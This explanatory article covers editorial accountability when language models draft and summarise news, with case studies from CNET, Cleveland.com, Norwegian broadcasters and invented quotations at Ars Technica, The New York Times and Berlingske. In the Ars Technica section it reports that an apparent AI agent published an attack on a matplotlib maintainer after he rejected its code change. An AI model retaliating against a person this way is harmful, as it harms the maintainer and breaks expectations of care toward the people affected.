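# Editorial accountability when language models draft and classify the news

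## What editors answer for when a model writes or sorts the news

Editorial accountability is the duty of a named editor or publisher to answer for what a news organisation publishes, correct its errors, and accept sanctions when it breaks the profession's rules. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft articles, summarise documents, write headlines, label stories and sort the material that reaches reporters. This complicates the duty, because an editor who publishes the result answers for sentences and choices that no colleague made.

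The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which regulates much of the British press, applies its Editors' Code to all published content, whatever tools were used to produce it. Steigenberger writes in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* (2026) that responsibility "always rests with the publisher". IPSO is a press council, a self-regulatory body that judges complaints about published journalism against a code of practice. The first clause of its code requires editors to take care not to publish inaccurate or misleading material, to keep comment apart from fact, and to correct significant errors promptly and with due prominence. Press councils' sanctions work mostly through publicity. The German Press Council, which has amended its code with AI in mind, can at most issue a reprimand (*Rüge*), which the publication normally has to print.

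The stage at which a model was used in producing a story matters for finding errors before publication. Knowing who must answer for an error does not help anyone find it in time.

### Where a model can act on a story

When a town council votes to close a library, software may get to the story before any reporter does. Monitoring systems scan posts, records and announcements for unusual events, and ranking systems score what they find against a model of news value. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of 209 publications and other records on AI in journalism, lists Reuters Tracer and Dataminr among the systems newsrooms have used for this. Such a system contains a classifier, a model that assigns a label or score to a text. If the classifier scores the council's agenda too low, the reporter never opens it. This false negative is probably the hardest error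 in the process for an editor to notice, because it leaves no text to read. It is also hard to complain about, because press councils judge what a newspaper printed.

If the item gets through, somebody has to deal with a three-hour recording of the meeting. The Associated Press has a project that transcribes and summarises such meetings, and a model can then write the draft from the summary. Sorrentino and colleagues report that 73 per cent of news organisations use AI to automate news writing. But their category includes much older software as well as language models, so the share of newsrooms where a language model writes whole drafts is presumably lower.

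The boundaries of acceptable AI use are unclear in editing. The *Financial Times* appended a note to an article by a Harvard Kennedy School professor who had broken its rules by using AI to condense his own text. Tofel (2026), in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, doubts that the rule makes sense, since Microsoft Word has been flagging people's sentences for years. But condensing an article, unlike flagging a sentence, involves deciding which facts to keep.

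Finally, the story needs labels. The BBC's Juicer tags articles with the people, places, organisations and things they mention. A wrong place tag is a nuisance to anyone searching the archive. But if readers can see a label, such as one that marks an article as opinion or left-wing, it is a published claim about the article, and the editor is as responsible for it as for any other sentence.

### Templates, and what went wrong with them

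Newsrooms automated some of this work long before language models. *Automated Journalism* (Yeung and Dodds, 2024) reports that the Associated Press and *The New York Times* have produced routine finance and sports items by machine for over a decade. These systems usually relied on templates, in which a person writes the sentences in advance, leaves gaps for names and numbers, and adds rules for when to use each sentence. The program then fills the gaps from structured data, such as a table of results. *On Controlled Change* (Dodds, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes a template bot that *The Washington Post* used to post scores and medal counts during the 2016 Olympics. A template cannot add information that is missing from the data, so when a story is wrong, either the data was wrong or somebody wrote a bad rule.

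The best-known example is from June 2017, when Quakebot, a *Los Angeles Times* program that turns US Geological Survey alerts into short articles, reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology had been using new information to relocate the earthquake's epicentre. The Survey's software misread their work as a current event, and an automatic alert went out by email. CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* says the newspaper quickly had to retract the story. The error was in the data Quakebot received, which is where an editor of template stories would have learned to look for it.

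### How a model comes to write what its source does not support

A language model is a probability distribution over text, which its developers fit to an enormous body of writing. It produces an article by generating likely words one after another rather than by filling fixed gaps. Given the transcript of the council meeting, a model will mostly follow it, but patterns from its training also influence every word, and nothing in the finished sentence shows which parts came from the transcript and which from training. The result can be a hallucination, which is output stated as fact that has no support in the source material or the world. In the library story, the draft might report the 6–3 vote as 7–2, which contradicts the transcript, or say that the library opened in 1962, which is false and which nobody said at the meeting. Names, dates, quantities and relations between people are typical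 additions in news summaries, and *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) traces them to two recurring causes, weak grounding in the source and too much reliance on what the model retained from training.

There is a mathematical account of why this happens at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare two tasks: writing a statement, and merely judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that writing is the harder one, in the following sense:

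err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the rate at which a model generates errors after only its first stage of training, and err_iiv is the rate at which the same model misclassifies statements when asked to judge whether they are valid, given an even mix of valid statements and errors. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to plausible wrong ones, and δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data, which the paper argues is small. For arbitrary facts the ratio is also small, because a person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. So the model errs in writing at least about twice as often as it errs in judging, even if the training text contains no falsehoods. As a consequence, if 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthdays. Local news is full of facts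 like that, such as a councillor's age or the year a library opened.

The bound applies to the model before its developers refine it, and refinement could in principle teach it to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think the incentives discourage this, because most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so guessing improves the score. When they asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two further explanations. One is a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, though this does not establish how often it happens on the inputs an editor cares about. The other is that developers tune models on human ratings, and human raters like answers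 that agree with them.

These errors are no easier to see when the prose is better. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), people rated summaries on five-point scales without knowing who or what had written them. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than those of five 2026 models on informativeness and faithfulness to the source. On coherence, the OpenAI and Anthropic models scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the humans. These gaps are modest, and the material ranged well beyond news. Still, a summary can be more coherent than a human's but less faithful to its source, and an editor skimming a clean draft mostly sees the coherence.

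### Reading a draft and checking it

Human review means that a person reads a model's output before anyone publishes it or acts on it. Verification means comparing each factual claim and quotation with the original source. An editor can review the library draft in two minutes and find nothing wrong, because a 7–2 vote is plausible. Only the recording shows that the vote was 6–3, and checking it takes up much of the time the model saved. Stenbom Swedling points out in *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?* (2026) that newsroom policies rely heavily on human supervision but rarely explain what it involves.

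A Quakebot spokesperson told iMediaEthics (2017) that an editor looks at each post before publication and that the Geological Survey is the posts' only source. In this case the alert itself was wrong, so an editor could not have caught the error just by comparing the post with it. Reading the alert with some suspicion would have been enough, because it was dated 29 June 2025, eight years in the future. According to a BBC News report, *California earthquake alarm sounded*, that date is why few other news organisations acted on the alert. Verification therefore has to include checking whether the source is reliable.

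People also tend to check a machine's output less than they would check the same claim from a person, a tendency called automation bias. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (2026) cites three experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, with a total of 1,372 participants. Participants adopted AI answers even when the researchers had deliberately made them wrong, and grew more confident regardless. The article's evidence from newsrooms is closer to anecdote, but it is consistent with the experiments. "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets," said Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is in charge of responsible AI at Czech Television. The Indian news site Scroll has capped the amount of AI-assisted output that staff must review, because checking it closely was wearing them out.

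Sorrentino and colleagues add a reason why journalists in particular might fall for this. In a newsroom, copy in house style has usually been through an editor, so the style suggests that someone has checked it. A model can reproduce the style without any checking, so on this view an editor who trusts its draft is following a sensible habit that no longer works.

### Deciding, knowing and taking the blame

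"Accountability" covers several things that used to sit with the same people. The division that Sorrentino and colleagues build their review on has three parts:

- **Decision rights**: who chooses what to publish, in what order and with what framing.
- **Epistemic warrant**: whose claims count as knowledge, and on what grounds anyone should believe the text.
- **Responsibility**: who has to answer for the outcome afterwards.

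A reporter who covers a council meeting in person chooses the angle, knows the vote because she heard it, and takes the call when the mayor complains. If a model drafts the story from a transcript, its draft largely sets the angle, and the vote count is only as trustworthy as the checking somebody does, but the newsroom still takes the mayor's call. The review describes this as a shift of authority from journalists to models, without any announcement in policy, that leaves journalists accountable but with less control over how the text is produced.

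It is uncertain how far this has happened. The review bases much of its argument on general research into how people use computers, and it ends by calling for empirical studies of newsrooms. Dodds and colleagues interviewed 13 editors, journalists and innovation managers in the Netherlands, who described writing guidelines, testing tools and supervising the output. This picture is calmer, but the evidence is also thin because the interviewees were describing their own practice and there were few of them. Both accounts could be right, since a journalist may officially be a supervisor but have no time to open the transcript.

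Elish (2019) named that last situation in *Moral Crumple Zones*, observing that blame for accidents in automated systems tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. The operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and they shut off pumps that should have kept running. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline attributed it primarily to human error.

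Stenbom Swedling applies the idea of the crumple zone to news by imagining a newsroom where AI agents pull company filings, write the earnings stories and distribute them instantly, while the journalists are there mainly to bear the liability. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) sets out two conditions that determine whether such blame would be fair. The person must have been practically able to act differently, and must have understood the situation well enough. A sub-editor who has to clear forty machine drafts in a shift without access to the filings meets neither condition. The publisher who bought the system and set the quota generally meets both, so the crumple zone describes the staff's position much better than the company's. Press council rulings against a publication put the formal blame in roughly the right place, but they do not stop the company from passing it down to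 whoever approved the draft.

Overseers also can't be relied on to pass responsibility back to the AI or its developer. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which an AI system narrowed its overseers' choices to six, four, two or one. The number of options made no difference to how much responsibility participants assigned to the AI or its developer.

### Tools for inspecting a model

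Researchers and companies have built tools to help people check a model's output. Some explain the output, for instance through feature attribution, which scores each word of an article by how much it contributed to a label. Others indicate how far to trust a claim, for instance by asking the model the same question several times and flagging the answers that vary. A third kind uses the numbers inside the model while it processes text, which Kalai and colleagues note carry some information about whether a statement is accurate.

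## CNET and Cleveland.com: a model drafts and a person edits

Newsrooms that let a model write whole drafts have so far relied mainly on people, rather than inspection tools, to catch its mistakes. CNET, an American technology site, tried this in 2022 and later reviewed all the stories it had produced this way, counting the errors its editors had missed. Cleveland.com, the online home of Ohio's largest newspaper, *The Plain Dealer*, adopted a similar arrangement in January 2026 but defined more clearly who should check what. The public information about its error rate comes mostly from the people who run it.

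### CNET's 77 explainers

In November 2022 the CNET Money team began using an in-house model to draft short explainers on personal finance, such as how to close a bank account. According to CNET, editors wrote an outline for each story, the model produced a draft, and an editor added to and corrected it before publication. The team published 77 of these explainers in a little over two months, about 1 per cent of the site's output. Gizmodo's *CNET Is Reviewing the Accuracy of All Its AI-Written Articles* reports a peak of 12 in one day. The byline was "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to hover over it to learn that AI was involved.

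In January 2023 the technology site Futurism revealed the project. CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, replied that an editor with expertise in the topic had reviewed and fact-checked every story. *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (Futurism, 2023) then identified three mistakes in "What Is Compound Interest?", one of the stories she had highlighted.

The first is easiest to see from the formula, a version of which appeared in the explainer:

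A = P(1 + r/n)^(nt)

Here P is the deposit, r the yearly interest rate, n the number of times a year the bank adds interest, t the number of years, and A the final balance. For $10,000 at 3 per cent, compounded once a year, A after one year is $10,300. The explainer gave the correct figure but said readers would "earn" $10,300, when they would earn $300. An editor would not have found the mistake by redoing the calculation, because the error was in the word "earn".

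The explainer also gave the interest on a $25,000 car loan at 4 per cent as a flat $1,000 a year. Borrowers pay interest only on what they still owe, so over five years of monthly payments the total comes to about $2,600 rather than $5,000. The third mistake was a claim that one-year certificates of deposit, a kind of fixed-term savings account, compound only once, when Chase Bank was selling one that compounded daily. CNET's correction introduced another error by confusing two ways of quoting an interest rate, and Gizmodo counted at least five inaccuracies in the article.

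The CNET Money team then audited all 77 stories. Roush (2023), in *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI stories*, cites The Verge's count of corrections on 41 of them, or 53 per cent. That count is a poor measure of how many stories were badly wrong, because the faults varied widely. Guglielmo wrote that a small number needed substantial correction, while others had incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague wording. In some, CNET replaced phrases that were "not entirely original". Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* mentions a piece on overdraft fees that closely matched an earlier one in Forbes Advisor. Guglielmo gave no breakdown, as CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* notes. The 41 is better understood as the number of stories that an editor had approved but CNET wanted to change on review.

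### Why the first edit missed so much

Lack of expertise can't fully explain the missed errors, because the same team found more once it looked for them. The editors probably missed errors partly because they had nothing to compare the drafts with. An editor can check a report of a council meeting against a recording, but a general explainer has no single source, so the editor must already know whether each sentence is right or look it up. After the audit, CNET promised to develop automatic citations for data and quotations, which suggests that the drafts had arrived without them.

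Gizmodo's explanation is that editors habitually look hardest at the places where a competent person might slip, but a model can go wrong in any phrase, and checking every one is tiring and slow. Futurism compared CNET's editors to the safety drivers in self-driving cars, who lose focus when they have little to do. Both explanations fit what psychologists know about automation bias, but they are journalists' guesses, and nobody watched CNET's editors at work.

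CNET's owner at the time, Red Ventures, had tested the tool before launch. The Verge reported in *CNET pushed reporters to be more favorable to advertisers, staffers say* that the company found the model was always faster than a human writer, but its work took much longer to edit than a staff member's. The company also found that the model wrote plausible sentences that were wrong and copied language from its training sources. Executives discussed these findings at a meeting in October 2022 and launched the tool anyway. Futurism quotes The Verge's source, who had attended a meeting about the tool's shortcomings, as saying that the company's leaders were "well aware" of both the errors and the copying.

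This makes Guglielmo's account of the copied passages look rather unfair. She wrote that either the editor had not used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had failed. That may be accurate for each story, but it places the fault at the last step, with the person who had the least say over whether to use the AI tool. This is close to the moral crumple zone Elish described. CNET's revised byline policy also placed responsibility on editors, by giving them a share of the byline on the AI-drafted stories they edited.

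CNET paused the tool. Futurism reported that executives at Red Ventures later told staff they were preparing to restart it with changes to the software and the editorial checkpoints. The damage to the site's reputation lasted longer, and by early 2024 Wikipedia's editors had downgraded their rating of its reliability. OECD's *CNET Downgraded by Wikipedia After AI-Generated Content Scandal* (2024) lists the episode as an AI incident. CNET's engine is four years old, and a current model would be unlikely to confuse a balance with earnings. The audit is therefore a bad guide to how often models err today, but it remains decent evidence that a named editor with relevant expertise can approve a wrong sentence in a simple article.

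### The rewrite desk in Cleveland

Newspapers used to keep a rewrite desk, where journalists took calls from reporters in the field and turned their notes into prose. In October 2025 Chris Quinn, the editor of Cleveland.com and *The Plain Dealer*, decided to revive it with a model doing the writing. The job advertisement, *AI Rewrite Specialist*, offered $65,000 to $70,000 a year. Quinn filled the post in January 2026 with Joshua Newman, who had been covering the University of Texas for another site. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) and The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* (2026) describe the same sequence:

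1. A reporter gathers the facts, types up notes and quotations, and sends them to the specialist.
2. The specialist prompts an in-house version of ChatGPT, supplied by the parent company Advance Local, to turn them into a full draft.
3. The specialist checks the draft and sends it back.
4. The reporter reads it a last time before publication.

This is a better design than CNET's. The draft is based on a reporter's notes, and the reporter who took them reads it last. If the model has altered a quotation, the reporter may remember the original. This matters because the model gets quotations wrong more often than anything else, according to Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk. About six weeks after the desk started, she told CJR that errors do come up in drafts but that none had been published. But a newsroom knows only about the published errors that somebody notices, and Guglielmo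 had been just as confident about the compound interest story.

The protection is weakest for the simplest stories. Some of the desk's output consists of rewritten press releases, and a reporter who only forwarded one has no memory to check the draft against. Cleveland.com shares the byline with "Advance Local Express Desk" if the reporter did minimal work, and otherwise names only the reporter. Quinn defends naming only the reporter by comparing AI to Microsoft Excel, whose help no newspaper discloses. But unlike Excel, AI can make up quotations, and his staff have to check for them.

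Quinn's case for the desk starts with the size of his newsroom, which has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71. He says reporters gain an extra workday each week when they don't have to write. The paper uses the desk mostly for short, straightforward stories from Lorain, Lake and Geauga counties, where it closed most of its bureaus more than a decade ago. Hannah Drown, who covers Lorain County, has spent some of her time at kitchen tables with farmers worried about a proposed land deal. She also broke a story about an overcrowded high school after an AI tool flagged it in school board transcripts. She told the *Post* that she still outlines each story and decides what the news is. If that is typical, she has kept most of the authority that Sorrentino and colleagues fear is passing to models. Parts of Lorain County may realistically get no coverage without the desk, which is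 a strong argument for it.

Four current and former *Plain Dealer* journalists, speaking anonymously because they feared retribution, told the *Post* that reliance on AI had hurt quality and morale. One said that AI-drafted stories go out with minimal guardrails, despite the paper's claims of thorough editing and fact-checking. Another had been criticised in a performance review for using AI too little. Quinn disputed the claim about guardrails and said that a reporter and an editor review every story AI drafts.

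Both sides could be telling the truth, because a quick read-through is also a review. But Quinn has also promised verification, writing "We fact-check everything" in his February column, which The Lamp quotes at length. The critics did not point the *Post* to a published error that this process had missed, and Quinn did not describe the checking in enough detail for anyone to judge it.

### A byline on somebody else's story

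In September 2026 Cleveland.com published an Express Desk story about the resignation of Cuyahoga County's law director under the name of Kaitlin Durbin, its government reporter, who was on her honeymoon. *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper of Slapping Her Name on an AI* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Durbin objected on X, writing that she "did not write or review a word of it" and that the story drew on none of her past reporting. The site removed her name and added a note saying the byline had been used "in error". *The Cleveland Plain Dealer's AI department co-opted a staffer's byline* (Dynamics of Writing, 2026) reports that Quinn blamed a miscommunication between editors and said they had fixed it as soon as they saw her post.

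Nobody has alleged that the story itself was wrong. But Quinn had said that a reporter reviews every AI draft, and the reporter named in the byline had not seen this one. Perhaps another reporter had. Either way, the mistaken byline got past every check before publication, and the reporter it named caught it while reading her employer's website.

When a reporter writes her own story, the byline is rarely wrong, because the person who files the copy is the person it names. On a rewrite desk, the byline is added separately, and an editor can attach the wrong name. The byline also means less than it did. It used to mean that the named reporter gathered the facts, wrote the sentences and would answer for both. Under Cleveland.com's rules it no longer covers the writing, and in Durbin's case it did not even mean that she had read the story. Dynamics of Writing, a blog for journalism teachers,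 argues that readers could previously discount the AI byline and still trust reporters they knew, but now have reason to doubt every name on the site. That seems too strong for one mistake that the paper corrected quickly, though it would be about right if the mistake became common.

The replacement byline, "Cleveland.com Express Desk", solves the problem by naming nobody. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes its description, which mentions AI tools and review by staff. Quinn and his publisher still have formal editorial accountability for the story, but a reader who wants to know how the paper learned of the resignation has no reporter to ask.

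In October 2026, unionised journalists elsewhere in Ohio, at the *Akron Beacon Journal* and the Kent Ravenna *Record-Courier*, withheld their bylines for 14 days. Editor and Publisher's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines for 14 days over journalistic integrity concerns* reports that they wanted their employer to take their names off stories that feature a new AI chatbot.

### How many drafts one person can check

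A model does not make checking faster, so the more drafts an editor has to handle, the less time they have to check each one, whatever the policy is.

Quinn expects the reporters in his three outlying counties to file four stories a day. If each county had one reporter, the desk would receive 12 drafts a day, and one specialist working eight hours could spend 40 minutes on each. That is enough time to compare every quotation in a short local story with the notes. The actual time per draft depends on how many reporters use the desk, but the scheme is workable under these assumptions.

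The business site Quartz is a different matter. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found at least 52 articles under one reporter's name on 8 October 2026, on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity, and estimated that reporter's output at 20,000 words a day. The arithmetic for an eight-hour day is:

480 minutes ÷ 52 articles ≈ 9.2 minutes per article

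The average article would be about 385 words, which takes a minute and a half to read. That leaves under eight minutes to find the story, run the model, check the result and publish it. If an article had ten facts worth checking and the reporter spent all of that time on them, each would get about 45 seconds. The reporter may work longer days or have help that the byline does not show. Waugh also inferred the heavy use of AI, partly from an AI detector's result on one feature, and such results are weak evidence. The number of articles is much stronger evidence, and it makes careful checking less likely whether or not a model wrote them. Most of the articles are rewrites of other sources, so an error in the original would probably be repeated.

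Keeping the texts short does not prevent all errors. *The Daily Beast* tried using AI to write 150-word summaries of news stories, and *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) reports that an error got through despite the guardrails. Business Insider has chosen a narrow range of subjects instead. Its AI News Desk began as a month-long pilot in which human editors oversaw items such as chief executives' obituaries and the latest Powerball jackpot, according to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*. Editors can verify a jackpot in seconds, but an obituary takes longer to check, and a mistake in it is much more hurtful.

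### Human approval in four Norwegian newsrooms

In *The GenAI Catch-22*, Reisjå and Løvlie (2026) studied the use of AI at Norway's two main public broadcasters, NRK and TV2, and its two largest tabloids, *VG* and *Dagbladet*, during the 2025 parliamentary election. They conducted 13 interviews with nine people between January and November. Reisjå, then on study leave, is an NRK journalist, which helped with access and is a possible source of bias.

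All four organisations required a human to approve AI-generated content before publication and to mark any exceptions clearly. Their managers disagreed about how many errors to accept. Those at *VG* and *Dagbladet* said their organisations needed to tolerate more AI mistakes, at least while experimenting. The broadcasters, which have public mandates, were stricter, and TV2's manager said that two or three errors in every story would not be acceptable. The same rule can therefore permit quite different amounts of checking. *Dagbladet*'s manager described a tool that turns a story from another outlet, such as the *Daily Mail*, into a draft within seconds, so that the reporter can "fix it a bit, and post it".

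The clearest test was the party selection quiz, in which voters answer questions about policy and learn which parties agree with them. People completed TV2's quiz 918,000 times, in an election where 3.2 million voted. TV2's experienced political journalists were busy, so it gave the job to a student intern, along with two AI tools for searching the parties' programmes. She asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong, but often did not when it looked right. By her own count, four or five errors ended up in the quiz.

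She also missed that one AI-generated question used the phrase "working capital", which opponents of Norway's wealth tax use as an argument. Nothing in the question was false, so checking it against the programmes might not have revealed the slant. Finding it took somebody who knew the debate, and an economics journalist spotted it when the draft went round for comments. The intern then removed the phrase.

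*Dagbladet*'s quiz maker put his questions to two AI systems and double-checked the facts wherever their answers differed. This method finds some errors with little effort, but it misses any that the two systems share. Colleagues checked his quiz before publication, and he did not know whether they had used AI to do it.

NRK's quiz maker, the most experienced of those interviewed, ended up using AI least. He had planned to rely on it heavily, but he found errors, some serious, and concluded that correcting them took longer than doing the work himself. By then NRK had added more parties and more questions because it expected AI to save time, which left him with what he called "an insane amount of work". Reviewing AI output was also too time-consuming in an NRK project on TikTok videos, where staff could not read 10,000 AI-generated fact checks any more than they could watch 10,000 videos.

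Reisjå and Løvlie conclude that newsrooms depend on human expertise to supervise AI while their use of AI threatens to erode it. Ten months of interviews can't show that erosion, but they do suggest a quicker problem. Managers who expect a tool to supply the knowledge may give the task to someone who lacks it, and the approval rule then depends on a person who can't tell when the tool is wrong. None of the quiz makers at TV2, *VG* and *Dagbladet* had made a quiz before. In Cleveland, Quinn has raised the possibility of giving the rewrite job to reporters straight out of college, so that they learn what makes a good story. The reporter who took the notes would still read the draft last, but when the source is a forwarded press release, the newest person in the newsroom might be the main check.

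## Invented quotations at Ars Technica, The New York Times and Berlingske

CNET and Cleveland.com used a model to write articles. Even when a reporter writes the article, a model can introduce false words if the reporter uses it for research and copies its output into their notes. In the first half of 2026, Ars Technica, *The New York Times* and the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* published invented quotations that began this way.

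### How a blog post became a false quotation

Ars Technica is an American technology site owned by Condé Nast. On Friday 13 February 2026, it published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular charting library. He had rejected a code change from an account he took to be an AI agent, and the account then published an attack on him. Shambaugh described this on his blog, which Ars cited as the source of its quotations. One quoted sentence included the words "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the sentence does not appear in the blog and that Shambaugh had never spoken to Ars.

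Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter and one of the story's two authors, explained what had happened in a statement that Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reprints. He gave this sequence:

1. He had a draft from Thursday and wanted to add material from a new post on Shambaugh's blog. He was working from bed with COVID, a fever and very little sleep.
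2. He tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, to extract verbatim passages for his outline.
3. The tool refused to process the post, which he put down to content rules, because the post described harassment.
4. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why.
5. Somewhere in that exchange he picked up a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which ended up in his notes as quotations.
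6. He wrote from the notes without comparing them with the blog.

Techdirt instead attributes the refusal to Shambaugh's blog blocking AI crawlers. But if Edwards pasted the post into ChatGPT, as he says, the model had the actual text, and he still ended up with quotations that didn't match it.

The fifth step caused the error. Edwards had asked the first tool for exact passages, but he asked ChatGPT about a refusal, and nothing in his account suggests that he told it to preserve the wording. A model's answer can mix copied sentences with rewritten ones, and they look the same on the screen. When a reporter moves a line from the chat window to an outline, he also loses the record that it came from a model, and by the time he writes the article it looks like any other note.

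### Poilievre's speech

On 14 April *The New York Times* reported that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had secured a majority after Conservative members of Parliament defected to his Liberals. The article quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as saying in a March speech that if the "turncoats" had any integrity left, "they should resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow". Poilievre had not said this. The replacement quotation, which Tobitt prints beside the original, comes from an April speech in which Poilievre said that when members switch parties, "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out".

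The invented quotation is more exciting than the real speech and gets Poilievre's position wrong. It has him telling the defectors to resign at once and face the voters, whereas in the speech he proposed giving voters a way to remove them, set no deadline and did not call for anyone to resign. An editor who followed Canadian politics would have found the false quotation in character, since Poilievre was plainly angry about the defections. According to the editors' note quoted by Willison (2026), he also did not call the defectors "turncoats" in the April speech.

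The reporter was Matina Stevis-Gridneff, the paper's Canada bureau chief. A *Times* spokesperson told Cyca (*The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, 2026) that Stevis-Gridneff had used AI to find Poilievre's most recent public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like transcribed quotations from it, but one of the quotations was a summary. The links could help only if someone watched the speech and checked the quotations against it.

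The *Times* requires any newsroom use of generative AI to begin with factual information its journalists have vetted. That rule works when a model shortens a finished article, but it is hard to apply to a search, because the reporter is looking for facts that nobody at the paper has vetted yet. Cyca rejects the idea that this was only an error of haste, and she has a point, because asking a generative model for a politician's exact words was risky however much time the reporter had. Checking the answer, though, would have removed most of the risk.

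### A summary of an article the tool never received

In May, *Berlingske* published an article about a report from Denmark's Economic Council on protecting drinking water, which considered whether purifying the water would be cheaper for society than banning pesticides. The newspaper quoted the report as stating that purification must become very cheap before it would be preferable to a ban. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) gives the correct sentence, which is nearly the same but includes the words "despite uncertainty about both estimates" (translated) and presents the point as an observation by the council's chairmanship. The misquotation left out both, which made the claim sound more certain than it was.

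Another part of the article was much worse. Tobitt reports that the journalist had asked an AI tool to summarise what experts had said in an earlier *Berlingske* article, but had not included that article in the request. The tool produced a summary anyway. The published piece quoted three professors, giving their names and universities. The newspaper *Information* could not find two of them. A researcher with the third name did exist, but he worked at a different university and had not talked to *Berlingske*. *Berlingske* removed seven paragraphs and corrected two quotations.

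Older software would have stopped with an error message if the file was missing, but a language model can carry on and guess, which fits Kalai and colleagues' account of hallucination. The experts also had invented details that reporters normally treat as a sign of reliability, such as a job title and a named institution.

*Berlingske*'s rules allowed AI for research and summaries but not for producing articles directly. Using it to summarise the earlier article was therefore permitted, and the breach was publishing the output. Editor-in-chief Tom Jensen said that the newspaper does not let AI write its articles, that a journalist must work through whatever its tools produce, and that the reporter had broken both rules.

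### When "paraphrase" is the wrong word

Peter Vandermeersch edited the Dutch newspaper *NRC* for nine years and ran the Irish arm of its owner, Mediahuis. He then became the company's fellow for journalism and society and started a newsletter about journalism. Menno van den Bos, writing for *NRC*, found quotations he could not verify in 15 of the newsletter's 53 posts. In *I am admitting my mistake* (2026), Vandermeersch explained that he had summarised reports with AI tools and worked from the summaries, trusting them to be accurate. He wrote that he should have presented the words as paraphrases.

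Emily Bell of Columbia University's Tow Center, one of the people Vandermeersch misquoted, doesn't accept this. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), she describes how he attributed quotations to eight commentators, supposedly from a special issue on the future of journalism in which none of them appeared. Bell searched for any occasion on which she might have talked about "immersive knowledge" and found nothing he could have been paraphrasing.

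The difference affects how a newsroom should correct the error. An editor can remove the quotation marks from a fair paraphrase and keep the sentence. But if the person never expressed the view, the editor has to delete the sentence and any argument based on it. Edwards called his error a paraphrase too, while Ars called it fabrication. For the person quoted, both are false quotations, but "paraphrase" implies that the meaning is accurate, which an editor can confirm only by reading the source.

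Fintan O'Toole argues in *Once one of the most influential people in Irish media* (The Irish Times, 2026) that an AI-generated article is phoney even if it is accurate, because the journalist doesn't know whether it is true. This is the problem of epistemic warrant that Sorrentino and colleagues describe. O'Toole's argument fits Vandermeersch's method well, because Vandermeersch had only the summary to go on. It is too sweeping as an objection to all use of AI, since a reporter who checks a quotation against the original knows whether it is accurate.

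### Why line editing misses a plausible quotation

Steven Rosenbaum's book about AI, *The Future of Truth*, came out in May 2026. In *I wrote The Future of Truth* (Rosenbaum, 2026), he writes that the book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, with editors and proofreaders who challenged his citations. He later found 26 quotations that did not hold up. He had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine his language, and by his account it also "fixed" some quotations. This is another way false quotations can arise, because a writer can start with the correct words and lose them while using AI to polish the surrounding paragraph.

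The editors caught some of the model's errors, which Rosenbaum says included web addresses that led nowhere, false document identifiers and quotations with no source. They missed errors that read cleanly, including a remark attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher that she had never made. For the new edition, Rosenbaum quoted her correctly and texted her to confirm the words.

Line editors improve a text sentence by sentence, looking for bad grammar, contradictions, missing steps and claims that sound wrong. An invented quotation can have none of these problems. Quotation marks also give it some protection, because editors are supposed to leave a speaker's words alone, even awkward ones that they would rewrite in the author's own prose.

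Some made-up numbers show how little an editor learns from reading. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, gives:

odds of invention after reading = odds before × P(reads well | invented) / P(reads well | real)

Suppose one quotation in 100 is invented. Suppose also that 95 per cent of invented quotations read well, compared with 90 per cent of real ones, because real people ramble. A quotation that reads well then has about a 1 in 95 chance of being invented. Reading it carefully has barely helped the editor tell whether it is real, though she may feel more confident.

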